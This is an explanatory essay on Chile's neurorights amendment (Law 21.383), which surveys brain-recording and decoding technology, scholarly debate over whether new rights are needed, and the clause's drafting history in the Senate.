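# Neurorights in Chile and what they teach about protecting cognitive autonomy by law

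## Neurorights: the terms, the technology and the Chilean timeline

Neurorights are proposed or enacted legal rights that protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Neurotechnology includes devices and methods that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. The idea of neurorights took shape in two academic articles published in 2017. In 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of brain-recording headsets, to delete one user's data. The statute meant to turn the constitutional clause into detailed rules has progressed far more slowly.

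The interest at stake is cognitive autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices without covert or coercive interference. A brain implant could interfere with it, but so could an advertisement or a chatbot, neither of which needs data from the brain. Chile's reform therefore bears on whether a constitutional right of this kind protects anyone in practice, and on how much of the approach would carry over to persuasive and manipulative AI systems.

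### What the devices record and alter

Most consumer devices use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The method is about a century old, and the equipment is cheap and easy to shrink. The readings are crude because the skull blurs the signal between the neurons and the sensors. In *Neurotecnologías y neuroderechos*, the Chilean law professor Amunátegui Perelló (2025) describes the output as waves of different frequencies, which software turns into rather general information, such as how alert the wearer is or whether an image provokes a reaction. Products include toys and headbands for meditation or for tracking the attention of pupils or workers.

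Emotiv and a competitor, Neurosky, were already selling headsets for gaming and self-monitoring when Ienca and Andorno (2017) surveyed the market in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. They pointed out two things a buyer may not expect: the headset sends its data to an app, from which the data can end up in cloud storage, and brainwaves are distinctive enough to identify a person, much as a fingerprint does.

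Laboratories have more precise instruments. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the tiny magnetic fields of active neurons, which pass through bone with little distortion. Both need large, expensive machines, although engineers are trying to miniaturise MEG.

An implant records brain activity from inside the skull. Surgeons place small electrodes on or in the motor cortex, the strip of tissue that plans and controls movement, and software translates their signals into cursor movements or text. Engineers call such a link a brain-computer interface. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support a request to sell a device. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips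 in Human Brain*, more than thirty people have taken part in Neuralink's work so far, and the implant remains experimental. Synchron, an Australian company, instead uses a catheter to pass its electrodes through the jugular vein to blood vessels at the motor cortex.

Other devices act on the brain. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes and treats Parkinson's disease, among other conditions. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current through the scalp, and companies sell portable versions to healthy people who hope to think better. Stimulation can affect a person's sense of self. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of deep brain stimulation in which more than half of the patients reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) describes a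 man who had used a stimulator to treat depression for seven years and no longer knew whether his behaviour came from the device, the illness or himself. These patients agreed to treatment, so their cases are evidence that devices can alter a mind, but not that anyone has done so covertly.

### How far decoding has come by 2026

Decoding means inferring from recorded brain activity what a person saw, heard, intended or tried to say. Implants give the best results. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2021 clinical study in which a man with hand paralysis attempted to write by hand, and software turned his attempts into text at 90 characters a minute with 94 percent accuracy.

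Privacy worries centre on inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, and implants can now decode some of it. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes recordings from four participants. The researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time, as well as some of the free-form inner speech that arose while participants recalled sequences or counted. They also demonstrated ways to keep an interface from decoding private inner speech by accident.

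How accurately brain recordings can be decoded without surgery depends heavily on the machine and the task. Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta's AI laboratory in Paris, reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity. Thirty-five volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them while an MEG scanner or an EEG cap recorded their brains. The software interpreted half a second of activity around each keystroke using the rest of the sentence as context, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then adjusted the result towards plausible text. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* that with MEG the system got 29 percent of characters wrong on average, ranging from 18 percent for the best participant to 47 percent for the worst. With EEG, the technique used in consumer headsets, the error rate was 65 percent,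 even with a 64-sensor laboratory cap. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* reports that a second version reached up to 78 percent accuracy for whole words, again with MEG.

But the volunteers were moving their fingers, which gave the software motor signals and the exact timing of every letter. Decoding is much less accurate in tasks without such movement. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best reported word error rate for whole sentences in non-invasive speech decoding at 88 percent. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an unusually large set of recordings from one participant, with a vocabulary of only five words. Decoders identified silently read words 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With either EEG or MEG, they did essentially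 no better than guessing for inner speech.

Some published scores also overstate how well decoders read brain signals. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) shows that when people listen to or read known words, a decoder can narrow down the candidates from how long each word lasts, without using the brain signal. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) write in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that a decoder's text may be a verbatim transcript, a reconstruction of the meaning or a choice from a list of candidates, and that each needs a different test.

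A consumer headset in late 2026 can supply neural data, which is information obtained by measuring nervous system activity (the exact scope differs from law to law). It cannot transcribe its wearer's thoughts, but software can use the data to draw conclusions about mood, attention, intention or belief, which are called inferred mental data. Amunátegui Perelló expects these conclusions to become very revealing, and writes that reactions to images could expose a person's sexual, political or religious leanings. That may prove right, but the study on political views that Ienca and Andorno cite used fMRI scans, which a consumer headset cannot perform. Inferences about the mind also do not require brain recordings. Yuste and Goering mention research in which typing patterns on personal devices could help diagnose Parkinson's disease early.

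### Reading, altering and influencing

Lawmakers who want to protect the mind may be trying to prevent quite different acts. One is reading the mind, which means recording brain activity or drawing conclusions from it without the person's agreement. The interest at stake is mental privacy, or control over who learns what is in one's mind. *Neurorights* (2026), an article on legal reform in Brazil, extends mental privacy to inference as well as to access and collection.

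Mental integrity is protection against having one's mind altered or harmed without consent. Altering someone's mind with a device is a separate wrong from violating their privacy, since a stimulator can change a person's mood without revealing anything about them. Chile's constitution uses the older phrase "psychic integrity".

Words, images and design also influence people, through their eyes and ears. No legislature could ban all such influence, because it includes teaching, argument and ordinary advertising. Persuasion is influence on belief or choice, including by giving reasons that the person can see and weigh. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement by concealing the influence, deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A law against manipulation has to distinguish it from persuasion, whereas a law on brain recording can start from the presence of a sensor.

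Subliminal advertising is a hard case for any scheme built around devices. Neuromarketing companies study consumers' brain responses for advertisers, and Ienca and Andorno describe one that tested stimuli shorter than 30 milliseconds, too brief for conscious perception. The company may need brain recordings to design such an advertisement, but the person who later sees it wears no sensor. Under Ienca and Andorno's test, a threat to mental integrity requires direct access to and manipulation of neural signals, the absence of consent, and harm. A subliminal image would probably not meet that test. They placed subliminal advertising under a different right, psychological continuity, which extends their scheme somewhat beyond neurotechnology.

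### The two proposals of 2017

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, then at the universities of Basel and Zurich, asked whether existing human rights were enough to deal with neurotechnology. They concluded that some needed reinterpretation and that others might have to be new. Their four rights are:

- Cognitive liberty: people may decide for themselves about using neurotechnology, and no one may force it on them or use it on them without consent.
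- Mental privacy: others may not collect, store, use or delete information from a person's brain without authorisation. The right covers brain activity itself as well as the stored data.
- Mental integrity: no one may harm a person by tampering with their neural activity without consent.
- Psychological continuity: no one may change a person's identity, habitual preferences or patterns of thought by altering the underlying brain function without consent, even if no harm follows.

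The term "cognitive liberty" is older than the article. *On Neurorights* (2021), Ienca's later history of the field, traces it to work from the early 2000s that defined it as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". Ienca and Andorno did not treat mental privacy or mental integrity as necessarily absolute. They thought a court might order a brain scan of a suspect in special circumstances, but left open whether this would breach the protection against self-incrimination.

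The second proposal came from the Morningside Group, and Rafael Yuste, Sara Goering and colleagues published it in *Nature* in November 2017. The group's neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, some of them from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel, had met at Columbia University that May. They named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation (the enhancement of mental or physical abilities), and bias. They said these concerns applied to AI too. Their recommendations were more practical than Ienca and Andorno's. They said companies should share neural data only if the person has explicitly opted in, and states should strictly regulate the trade in such data, perhaps on the model of laws against selling organs. They also wanted clauses on "neurorights" in international treaties, and a convention to define prohibited uses.

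Yuste went on to found the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for five rights. In its current wording, the Neurorights Foundation lists them as:

- Mental privacy: people can keep data about their mental activity from unwanted disclosure.
- Identity: people keep control of their mental integrity and sense of self.
- Agency: people have freedom of thought and choose their own actions.
- Fair access to mental augmentation: rules ensure a just distribution of the benefits of neurotechnology.
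- Protection from algorithmic bias: technologies do not build in or amplify prejudice against people.

Both lists include privacy and, in different words, protection of the self. Only the Foundation's list includes algorithmic bias and access to enhancement, and both concern equality more than interference with the mind. The Foundation now says that neurorights "are not new human rights" and that existing treaties contain their basis.

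### From Columbia to the Chilean Senate

Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia, traces his concern to an experiment about a decade ago. His team used holographic lasers to change the activity of neurons in a mouse, causing a visual hallucination that steered its behaviour. In an interview with La Prensa (*Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, August 2026), he recalled thinking on the evening of the experiment that someone could do the same to humans.

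In January 2018 he spoke at Congreso Futuro, a science conference that Chile's Senate sponsors. His main ally there was Senator Guido Girardi, later the claimant in the case against Emotiv. Girardi chaired the Senate's Future Challenges committee, which prepares legislation on advances in science and medicine. The Neurorights Foundation's *Neurorights in Chile* also names the science minister and the Catholic University among its partners. Amunátegui Perelló teaches at that university, so his broadly favourable account of the reform comes from within one of the partner institutions.

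### How a right becomes enforceable in Chile

The reform added text to Article 19, number 1, of the Chilean constitution, which guarantees everyone the right to life and to physical and psychic integrity. The new text puts scientific and technological development at the service of people. It also requires a law to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Amunátegui Perelló reads this as one general principle and two rights, the privacy of neural data and cognitive liberty.

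The text itself sets no fines and names no supervisor. Duties, penalties and a supervisor come from an implementing statute, an ordinary law that puts a constitutional principle into effect. Some statutes leave enforcement to an authority alone, while others also include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the law.

Chileans can go to court without waiting for a statute by filing a *recurso de protección*. This fast constitutional action, under article 20, asks a court to stop a violation of certain listed rights, including those in article 19 number 1. A court of appeals hears the claim, and the losing side can appeal to the Supreme Court. Girardi used this route against Emotiv.

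### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

The dates of the Chilean reform follow the Neurorights Foundation and Amunátegui Perelló; three events abroad complete the list.

- January 2019: Yuste and Girardi meet to explore a constitutional amendment.
- 7 October 2020: Legislators introduce a bill on neurotechnology in the Senate.
- 17 December 2020: The Future Challenges committee unanimously approves the constitutional amendment.
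- 21 April 2021: The Senate approves the amendment and sends it to the Chamber of Deputies.
- 22 September 2021: The Chamber of Deputies approves it unanimously.
- 25 October 2021: The amendment becomes law as Law 21.383.
- 9 August 2023: The Supreme Court orders Emotiv to delete Girardi's brain data.
- April 2024: The US state of Colorado adds neural data to its privacy law.
- March 2025: The neurotechnology bill, which the Senate has passed unanimously, is still before the Chamber of Deputies.
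- June 2026: *Nature Neuroscience* publishes the Brain2Qwerty study.
- November 2026: The US Food and Drug Administration allows Neuralink's pivotal trial.

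## Deciding whether a new right is needed

The senators who proposed Chile's amendment in October 2020 argued that lawmakers had to protect a person's autonomy and psychic identity explicitly because no human rights text in force specifically mentioned them. López Silva, a philosopher of psychology, and Madrid, a law professor, examine this reasoning in *Acerca de la protección constitucional de los neuroderechos* (2022). Yuste's group at Columbia similarly argued that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has no provisions for neurotechnology because nobody could have foreseen it when the United Nations adopted the declaration in 1948.

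Bublitz (2022), a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, accepts the point about 1948 in *Novel Neurorights* but not the conclusion drawn from it. Drafters word human rights in general terms so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw. He therefore wants anyone who proposes a new right to show first where current law falls short. He himself argued in 2013 that the law should recognise cognitive liberty as a basic human right, so he is not hostile to the aim.

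Both camps accept roughly the same tests for a new human right. The international lawyer Philip Alston proposed in 1984 that a candidate should, among other things:

- reflect a fundamentally important value;
- be consistent with existing human rights law without merely repeating it;
- be capable of attracting a very high degree of international consensus;
- be precise enough to create identifiable rights and duties.

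The philosopher James Nickel adds that a new right should address a common and serious threat, burden others no more than necessary, and be feasible in most countries. Ienca and Andorno believe their four rights pass these tests. Bublitz finds that none of the five rights promoted by Yuste's group passes Alston's tests. A national constitution does not need worldwide consensus, but any legislature has reason to avoid rights that are vague or repeat existing ones.

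### Whether Chilean law already covered the ground

Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, argue that the amendment was redundant, drawing on two articles that Zúñiga-Fajuri and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021. Their first premise is that a new technology can threaten a right in a new way without changing what the right protects. The invention of new weapons, they point out, did not alter the content of the right to life. Their second premise is that Chilean law already protected the interests that neurotechnology threatens:

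- Article 19, number 1, of the constitution guaranteed physical and psychic integrity before the amendment.
- Article 19, number 4, guarantees respect for private life and, since 2018, the protection of personal data.
- Law 19.628 of 1999 regulates personal data. It gives special protection to sensitive data, including physical characteristics and states of physical or mental health, and lets people have their data corrected or deleted.
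- Law 20.120 of 2006 requires biomedical research to respect fundamental rights.
- Law 20.584 of 2012 requires informed consent in health care and treats medical records as sensitive data.

If both premises hold, the amendment adds no significant protection. It may even confuse judges, who now have two clauses on one subject.

Pino Pino (2024), in *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional*, reaches a similar conclusion by going through the new text phrase by phrase. The statement that technology serves people applies the older principle that the state serves the person. The protection of brain activity raises rules from ordinary statutes to constitutional rank. The rest is an instruction to the legislature, which Pino Pino reads broadly enough that Congress could use it to restrict, for example, children's use of certain online platforms.

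Constitutional rank protects a right from repeal by an ordinary majority, but psychic integrity and personal data already had that rank. Chile's amendment mainly adds an explicit mention of the brain, which defenders value as a signal. According to López Silva and Madrid, the senators wanted explicit support for a protection that already existed, because they regarded brain information as too personal to treat as ordinary data. López Silva and Madrid think the 2018 guarantee was enough and see no clear technical need for the amendment, but they welcome placing brain activity beside psychic integrity. Bublitz also concedes that separating a specific right from a general one can serve a doctrinal or symbolic purpose, though he asks for compelling reasons to do so.

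Other defenders say that existing law has gaps. Ienca and Andorno note that lawyers disagree on the definition of privacy, so it is unclear whether it covers the contents of a person's mind. For example, in *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (2020), Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues found that European human rights law does not forbid all brain-reading of criminal suspects without their consent. An absolute right to mental privacy would forbid it, but a legislature may want courts to keep the option, and Ienca and Andorno did not rule it out either.

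Data protection does not address the removal of an implanted brain-computer interface against the user's will. *Consent in flux* reports Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that such removal violates mental integrity and psychological continuity, because the device has become part of how the person thinks. Chile's older guarantee of psychic integrity could plausibly cover such a case, but a court would have to work out how.

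The two sides have moved closer since 2017. In *On Neurorights*, Ienca proposes treating neurorights by default as updated readings of existing rights, and calling a neuroright new only if it passes tests like Alston's. The Brazilian article *Neurorights* reports that some of the literature takes a similar view.

### Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is the existing right closest to cognitive autonomy. It appears in Article 18 of both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds Chile. Lawyers distinguish between holding thoughts and beliefs and expressing or practising them. States may limit outward conduct under certain conditions, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, stated in 1993 that they may not place any limits on freedom of thought itself. It also stated that the right covers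 thoughts on all matters, not only religion.

Very few human rights are absolute in this way. The right to privacy, for example, forbids only arbitrary interference, so a court can weigh it against other interests. On paper, freedom of thought is also stronger than Chile's amendment, which leaves Congress to set the conditions for using technology on people.

The weakness of cognitive liberty is that its content remains largely unexplored, as *On Neurorights* acknowledges. Amunátegui Perelló argues that freedom of conscience has always centred on expressing one's beliefs, especially religious ones. He thinks cognitive liberty has to be a separate right because secretly using a device to induce a mood in someone suppresses no belief. His argument fits how lawyers have used freedom of conscience better than it fits what the treaty allows, since the Committee expressly protects holding thoughts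 as well as expressing them.

A court applying the right to neurotechnology would first have to decide whether "thought" includes emotions and unconscious reactions. It would then have to decide which influences violate the right. Because the right is absolute, no public interest can justify a violation, so if every influence on thought counted as one, teaching and advertising would be unlawful. Judges can keep the right absolute only by defining a violation narrowly, which requires an account of manipulation. *On Neurorights* concedes that manipulation has no clear definition. Bublitz finds that legal protection against it is scattered across doctrines such as undue influence and may have loopholes. He thinks lawmakers need a theory of manipulation more than another declaration against it. A new right to cognitive liberty or free will would face the same problem.

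Several authors would still rather develop the existing right to freedom of thought than add a new one. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* calls for an inviolable freedom of thought, arguing that no common interest could justify searching a driver's brain data for political or religious views. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, from the medical journal publisher JMIR, reports that the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre opposes both new rights and amendments to existing ones. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, disagrees and proposes cognitive liberty as an umbrella for self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy. The Neurorights Foundation reviewed seven human rights treaties and judged their protection of brain data insufficient. That finding supports a new right only if general guarantees such as Article 18 cannot protect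 brain data, which is the point in dispute.

### Rights inflation and missing legal groundwork

Rights inflation is the tendency to call everything desirable a human right. Bublitz argues that human rights have force because they are few and override ordinary political aims. Each unnecessary addition weakens that force, so five new rights at once need a very strong justification.

New rights also have costs. They limit what a democratic majority may decide, and Bublitz gives three examples:

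- Strict rules on neural data could obstruct useful research.
- Strong mental privacy could deprive courts of evidence.
- A right to mental enhancement could change job markets and schools.

He does not think Yuste's group did the legal work needed to justify such drawbacks. He knew of no peer-reviewed publication in human rights or constitutional law that clearly defined any of the proposed rights except mental privacy. He adds that neuroscientists are experts on what would be regulated, but not on regulation.

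He judges the individual rights by Alston's tests. He finds the rights to personal identity and free will too vague because philosophers have long disputed whether anyone has "ultimate control" over their decisions, and he thinks a constitution should not take on that dispute. He argues that a right to mental privacy repeats the general right to privacy. In his view, cultures disagree too much about enhancement for there to be an international right to it, and algorithmic bias belongs in a wider law on AI.

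Ienca and Andorno agree that rights inflation is a danger, but they cite genetics as a case where new rights were justified. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information and adapted older rights to the new field. So a technology can give rise to a specific and useful new right. But such declarations do not bind states, so the precedent supports careful international guidance more than a constitutional amendment.

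They also argue that cognitive liberty cannot inflate the list of rights, because every other liberty depends on it. This argument is less convincing, because it shows that the interest is important but not that existing law neglects it. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo made almost the same claim about freedom of thought in 1937.

Bublitz declined to judge the Chilean amendment, saying he did not know Chilean law well enough. The objection about rights inflation applies more to the senators' original plan than to the adopted text, which names none of the five rights and, Belisario and colleagues conclude, created no specific new human right. Critics who call the amendment redundant therefore have little basis for also objecting that it inflates the constitution. Their complaint about inadequate groundwork is more serious. No legislator in either chamber voted against the amendment, which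 Belisario and colleagues take as a sign that Congress never properly debated it.

### Rights of persons and rights of brains

Pablo López-Silva, Madrid's co-author, argues that neurorights rest on a mereological fallacy, which means attributing to a part (the brain) what is true only of the whole (the person), such as feeling fear or making a choice. He concludes that a law centred on the brain protects the wrong thing, because rights belong to whole persons. *Neurorights in the Constitution* finds the reasoning he objects to in many papers that support neurorights, namely that protecting brain activity defends humanity because brain activity makes us human.

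A right can protect something other than its holder. For example, confidentiality rules protect medical records for the sake of patients, without giving the records rights. Article 19 of Chile's constitution likewise grants its guarantees to all persons.

López-Silva imagines a patient who consents to having their brain reprogrammed and then suffers severe psychological damage. A rule against altering neural activity without consent would not cover that case, while a rule against psychological harm might. A rule on brain activity could also be far too broad if read literally, because every conversation changes the participants' brains. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to regulate a device, a change in the brain or an effect on the person's mental life.

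### Learning about minds without brain data

Susser and Cabrera (2023) object in *Brain Data in Context* that a brain-centred right protects too little. Mental privacy depends on what others learn about a person's mind, and they can learn a good deal from sources other than the brain, such as social media. A brain recording reveals little until someone combines it with information about behaviour or circumstances. A right limited to brain data would therefore miss many of the same inferences when they are drawn from other data. Susser and Cabrera also fear that stressing what is distinctive about the brain will weaken efforts to pass stronger privacy law for everyone.

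Susser and Cabrera use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Under this theory, it may be appropriate to send a patient's brain scan to a doctor but not to an advertiser, even though the data are the same. After looking at health care, criminal justice and marketing, they conclude that brain data raise serious concerns, but "at least for now" the same ones as gene sequencing or online surveillance.

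Defenders reply that neural data are special. Ienca and Andorno point out that people have little conscious control over their brain signals, and that the information is hard to separate from the brain process that produces it. Interrogators have long used speech, pulse or sweat to find out what people think, but Ienca and Andorno expect neurotechnology to reveal much more. They also cite an experiment in which researchers recorded volunteers' brain responses to acronyms such as "DVD", and a computer then identified each volunteer from those responses with 94 percent accuracy. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies* adds that neural data are often harder to anonymise than other health information.

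Susser and Cabrera answer that genetic data are just as intimate and also identify people. Brain patterns change with mood, surroundings and age, which makes long-term identification less certain. It is still an open question whether neural data can be traced to an individual as DNA can. De Lora (2026) raised it in a November newspaper column, *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*. The argument for special treatment is stronger for implants and laboratory scanners than for consumer EEG, whose signal is too crude to reveal much by itself.

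Some defenders accept the criticism and widen the right. Farahany told JMIR that any biometric data used to infer a person's mental state deserve more protection. *On Neurorights* similarly extends mental privacy to information inferred from "proxy data", such as behaviour. Widening the right solves the problem of protecting too little, but it gives up the claim that brain data are special. The justification is now that someone is inferring a person's mental state, whatever sensor or app supplied the data.

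A wider right then needs some other limit. People constantly infer each other's moods and intentions, and Susser and Cabrera note that we generally see nothing wrong with this. A workable rule would have to specify what makes an inference objectionable, perhaps the fact that a company makes it secretly or uses it against the person.

### Legislating before the harm arrives

Belisario and colleagues also argue that the case for constitutional protection rests partly on speculation about future scenarios. In their view, a law should answer a clear public need, and they see no evidence of the risks the neurorights bill is meant to counter. They add that premature rules may hold back research, a worry clinicians also raised about the bill. They would prefer technical guidelines that officials can revise, or regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials under flexible rules. Bublitz suspected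 in 2022 that neurotechnology would not cause widespread human rights concerns for another decade, and saw that as time for debate.

López Silva and Madrid dispute that the threat is distant. They cite Neuralink, Kernel Flow (a headset that measures brain activity with infrared light) and a Facebook project for typing by thought. Even a distant threat could justify a new right. Ienca and Andorno adopt the philosopher Charles Beitz's view that human rights protect urgent interests against predictable dangers, and a danger can be predictable before it is common.

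The evidence up to 2026 supports each side on different threats. Implants can decode some inner speech, but only in research participants, and no consumer headset can transcribe thoughts. Yuste warns of "brain hacking", in which someone reads and then controls a mind by manipulating its neural activity; he has demonstrated such control in mice. Headset companies' storage of brain recordings was already a practical concern in 2021, because the products were on sale. Lawmakers could have dealt with stored recordings at once and taken more time over the control of thoughts.

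### Which objections count against any new right

The redundancy objection is the most far-reaching, because if existing law already gives people the protection they need, a new right is unnecessary however it is worded. The inflation objection holds only if the new right is unnecessary or trivial, so it depends largely on the redundancy objection. The speculation objection is a reason to wait, and it weakens as the technology improves.

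The mereological objection concerns wording, since a legislature can answer it by protecting persons and their mental lives instead of brains. The objection that brain-centred rights protect too little also concerns wording, and it rests on the premise that mental privacy deserves protection. Susser and Cabrera's further claim, that brain data raise no distinct concerns, supports the redundancy argument instead. Redrafting can usually fix vagueness. For example, many regulatory texts use "brain data" without defining it, according to *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*. Free will may be an exception, because the concept itself is vague.

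### A gap test for stored brain recordings

To find gaps in the law, Bublitz recommends that lawmakers identify the problem, examine it under current law, evaluate the result ethically and only then look for improvements, starting with amendments to existing rules. The six questions below build on that method and also cover whether people can enforce the current law and whether other kinds of data raise the same problem.

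Suppose a Chilean buys an EEG headset in early 2021, before the amendment. The company stores the user's recordings on its servers. The user later closes the account and asks the company to delete the recordings. The company deletes the ones filed under the user's name but keeps a copy without the name for research.

1. **What is the conduct, and which interest does it harm?** The user agreed to the recording, so the problem is that the company keeps the data afterwards. This affects mental privacy. Nobody has altered the user's mind, so mental integrity is not at stake.

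2. **Does existing law, fairly read, already forbid it?** For the named recordings it does. Law 19.628 covers information about any identified or identifiable person and includes a right to deletion. The unnamed copy is harder. The company will say that it no longer concerns an identifiable person, while the user can answer that brain signals may reveal who produced them. Law 20.120 might require consent for the research, but it is unclear how that law applies to a company that collects data through a consumer product.

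3. **Can the user enforce the law?** The user can go to court and rely on article 19, number 4, including through a *recurso de protección*. But people rarely sue over a copy they do not know about, and in early 2021 Chile had no data protection agency to look for it. Congress had been discussing a bill to create one since 2017. A new right would not supply inspectors.

4. **Does the same problem arise with other data?** It does. The maker of a sleep tracker or a typing app could keep an unnamed copy in the same way, so a remedy limited to brain recordings would leave those users exposed.

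5. **What is the smallest change that would solve it?** Congress could amend the data protection law to define when data count as anonymous, list neural data as sensitive and give an agency the power to inspect companies. Bublitz suggests a similar step for the European Union: if its list of sensitive data leaves out some neural data, lawmakers can add them.

6. **Would a new constitutional right add a duty that the smaller change could not?** In this case it would not. A clause on brain activity might encourage judges to treat the unnamed copy as personal data, and it might push Congress to act. But the company's duty to delete the recordings, and the penalty for refusing, would still have to come from an ordinary law. Belisario and colleagues say much the same of Girardi's later case against Emotiv, which they think the courts should have decided under data protection law.

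## Writing the clause: how Chile's constitutional text changed

The clause that Chile adopted in 2021 leaves companies' duties, and the penalties for breaching them, to an ordinary law. The senators who began the reform had proposed a stronger clause, a ban that people could have enforced directly in court, but that version lasted about six months. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the official legislative history, reproduces the Senate's drafts, committee reports and debates. The table summarizes each version, ending with the published law.

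| Date | Version | What the text provided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2020 | Senators' motion | No authority or individual may use technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's physical and psychic integrity without due consent. Only a statute may limit this right or define valid consent. |
| 22 January 2021 | President's amendment | Scientific and technological progress serves people and respects their life and their physical and psychic integrity. |
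| 22 January 2021 | Girardi's amendment | Everyone has a right to "cerebral inviolability". Others may access, record or intervene in neural activity only in cases set by law and with consent. A separate addition protects mental intimacy and neural data. |
| 22 January 2021 | Coloma's amendment | Integrity includes protection of identity and freedom against alterations caused by any medical intervention. The motion's ban stays. |
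| April 2021 | Committee compromise | Science and technology serve people and respect life and integrity. A statute regulates the requirements and conditions for their use on people, and must strive especially to safeguard brain activity and the information from it. |
| 25 October 2021 | Published law | As in April, but the statute also covers restrictions on use, and it must safeguard brain activity, not merely strive to. |

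### The motion: a ban on altering people

Five senators from across the political spectrum signed the motion: Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti. As López Silva and Madrid reconstruct the senators' reasoning, scientists will map the brain whatever lawmakers think, and patients stand to benefit, so the law should focus on preventing abuse.

A long preamble described a "right to neuroprotection" built on the Morningside Group's four areas of concern. The proposed article itself did not mention three of those areas, privacy, enhancement and bias. Yuste told the Senate's Future Challenges committee that "psychic integrity" was meant to sum up privacy, freedom, consent, dignity and identity, and that a statute would develop them.

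The ban would have been fairly easy to apply. A claimant would have had to show that someone used technology on them, that it changed or disturbed their integrity, and that they had not properly consented. A judge could have applied that test before Congress passed any statute, although consent would have been hard to assess because the motion left its requirements to Congress. The sponsors wanted people to be able to sue. Their preamble pointed out that the *recurso de protección* would cover a clause in article 19, number 1.

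The ban on altering people was broad. It covered "any technological mechanism", which clearly included a brain stimulator and arguably a phone app, because the phrase was not limited to devices that touch or measure the brain. The word "technological" did exclude ordinary human contact, which a ban without some such limit would have covered. Ennio Vivaldi, the rector of the University of Chile, told the committee that a mother who touches her child's head sets off brain chemistry much like that of a tranquilliser.

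It is much less clear that the ban covered reading brain activity. A headset that secretly records brainwaves does not increase or decrease anyone's integrity, and it is debatable whether the recording "disturbs" it. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who supported the reform, assured the committee that the text included mental privacy, but a judge would have found little in the wording to support that.

María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector at the Catholic University of Maule, raised other drafting problems. The phrase "No authority or individual" might leave out companies and other groups. Courts could probably fix this, since the *recurso de protección* can be used against a company, as it was in the 2023 Emotiv case. Her objection about consent was more serious. If the ban applied only "without due consent", a person could validly agree to have their integrity disturbed, and some people with intellectual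 disabilities could not give proper consent.

Yuste replied that a statute would require medical consent, as strict as for an organ transplant, rather than the weak consent people give to apps. Senator Rabindranath Quinteros later went further on the Senate floor, arguing that not even consent could justify outside control of a mind for anything but strictly medical purposes. The motion did not settle how strict consent should be or whether it could justify such control.

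### Integrity or privacy

Paulina Ramos, a bioethics lawyer at the Catholic University of Chile, asked why the new text belonged in number 1 of article 19, which protects life and integrity, rather than number 4, which protects private life and personal data. Colombara answered that someone who learns another person's thoughts invades their privacy, but someone who induces thoughts or desires in them takes away their capacity to decide. He considered number 1 general enough to cover both, but admitted that others might reasonably disagree. Every later version kept the text in number 1, though Girardi's amendment would also have added text to number 4.

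Abel Wajnerman, a philosopher of neuroscience at Alberto Hurtado University, wanted the committee to decide whether mental privacy was an absolute right. He said some scholars would accept a painless brain scan under a court order, while others regard information taken from the brain as testimony, so extracting it by force would violate the right against self-incrimination. The committee's report records no decision, but the motion let Congress limit the right by statute, so the right was presumably not absolute.

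### The request for constitutional lawyers

The committee discussed the motion in four sessions in October and November 2020, together with the companion bill on neurotechnology. It heard mainly from university rectors, neuroscientists and philosophers, and from the science minister, Andrés Couve, who is also a neuroscientist. It approved the motion 5–0. The official report is dated 4 December, but the Neurorights Foundation dates the committee's approval about two weeks later.

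The full Senate took up the motion on 16 December. The amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators in office, or 29 of 43. In his opening speech, Girardi said that Neuralink had already built an interface for sending thoughts from one brain to another. Neuralink had in fact shown an implant that recorded a pig's neural activity, as his own motion stated. Yuste had told the committee that no neurotechnology product then on sale was a cause for concern. No senator corrected Girardi, and one, Jaime Quintana, repeated his claim.

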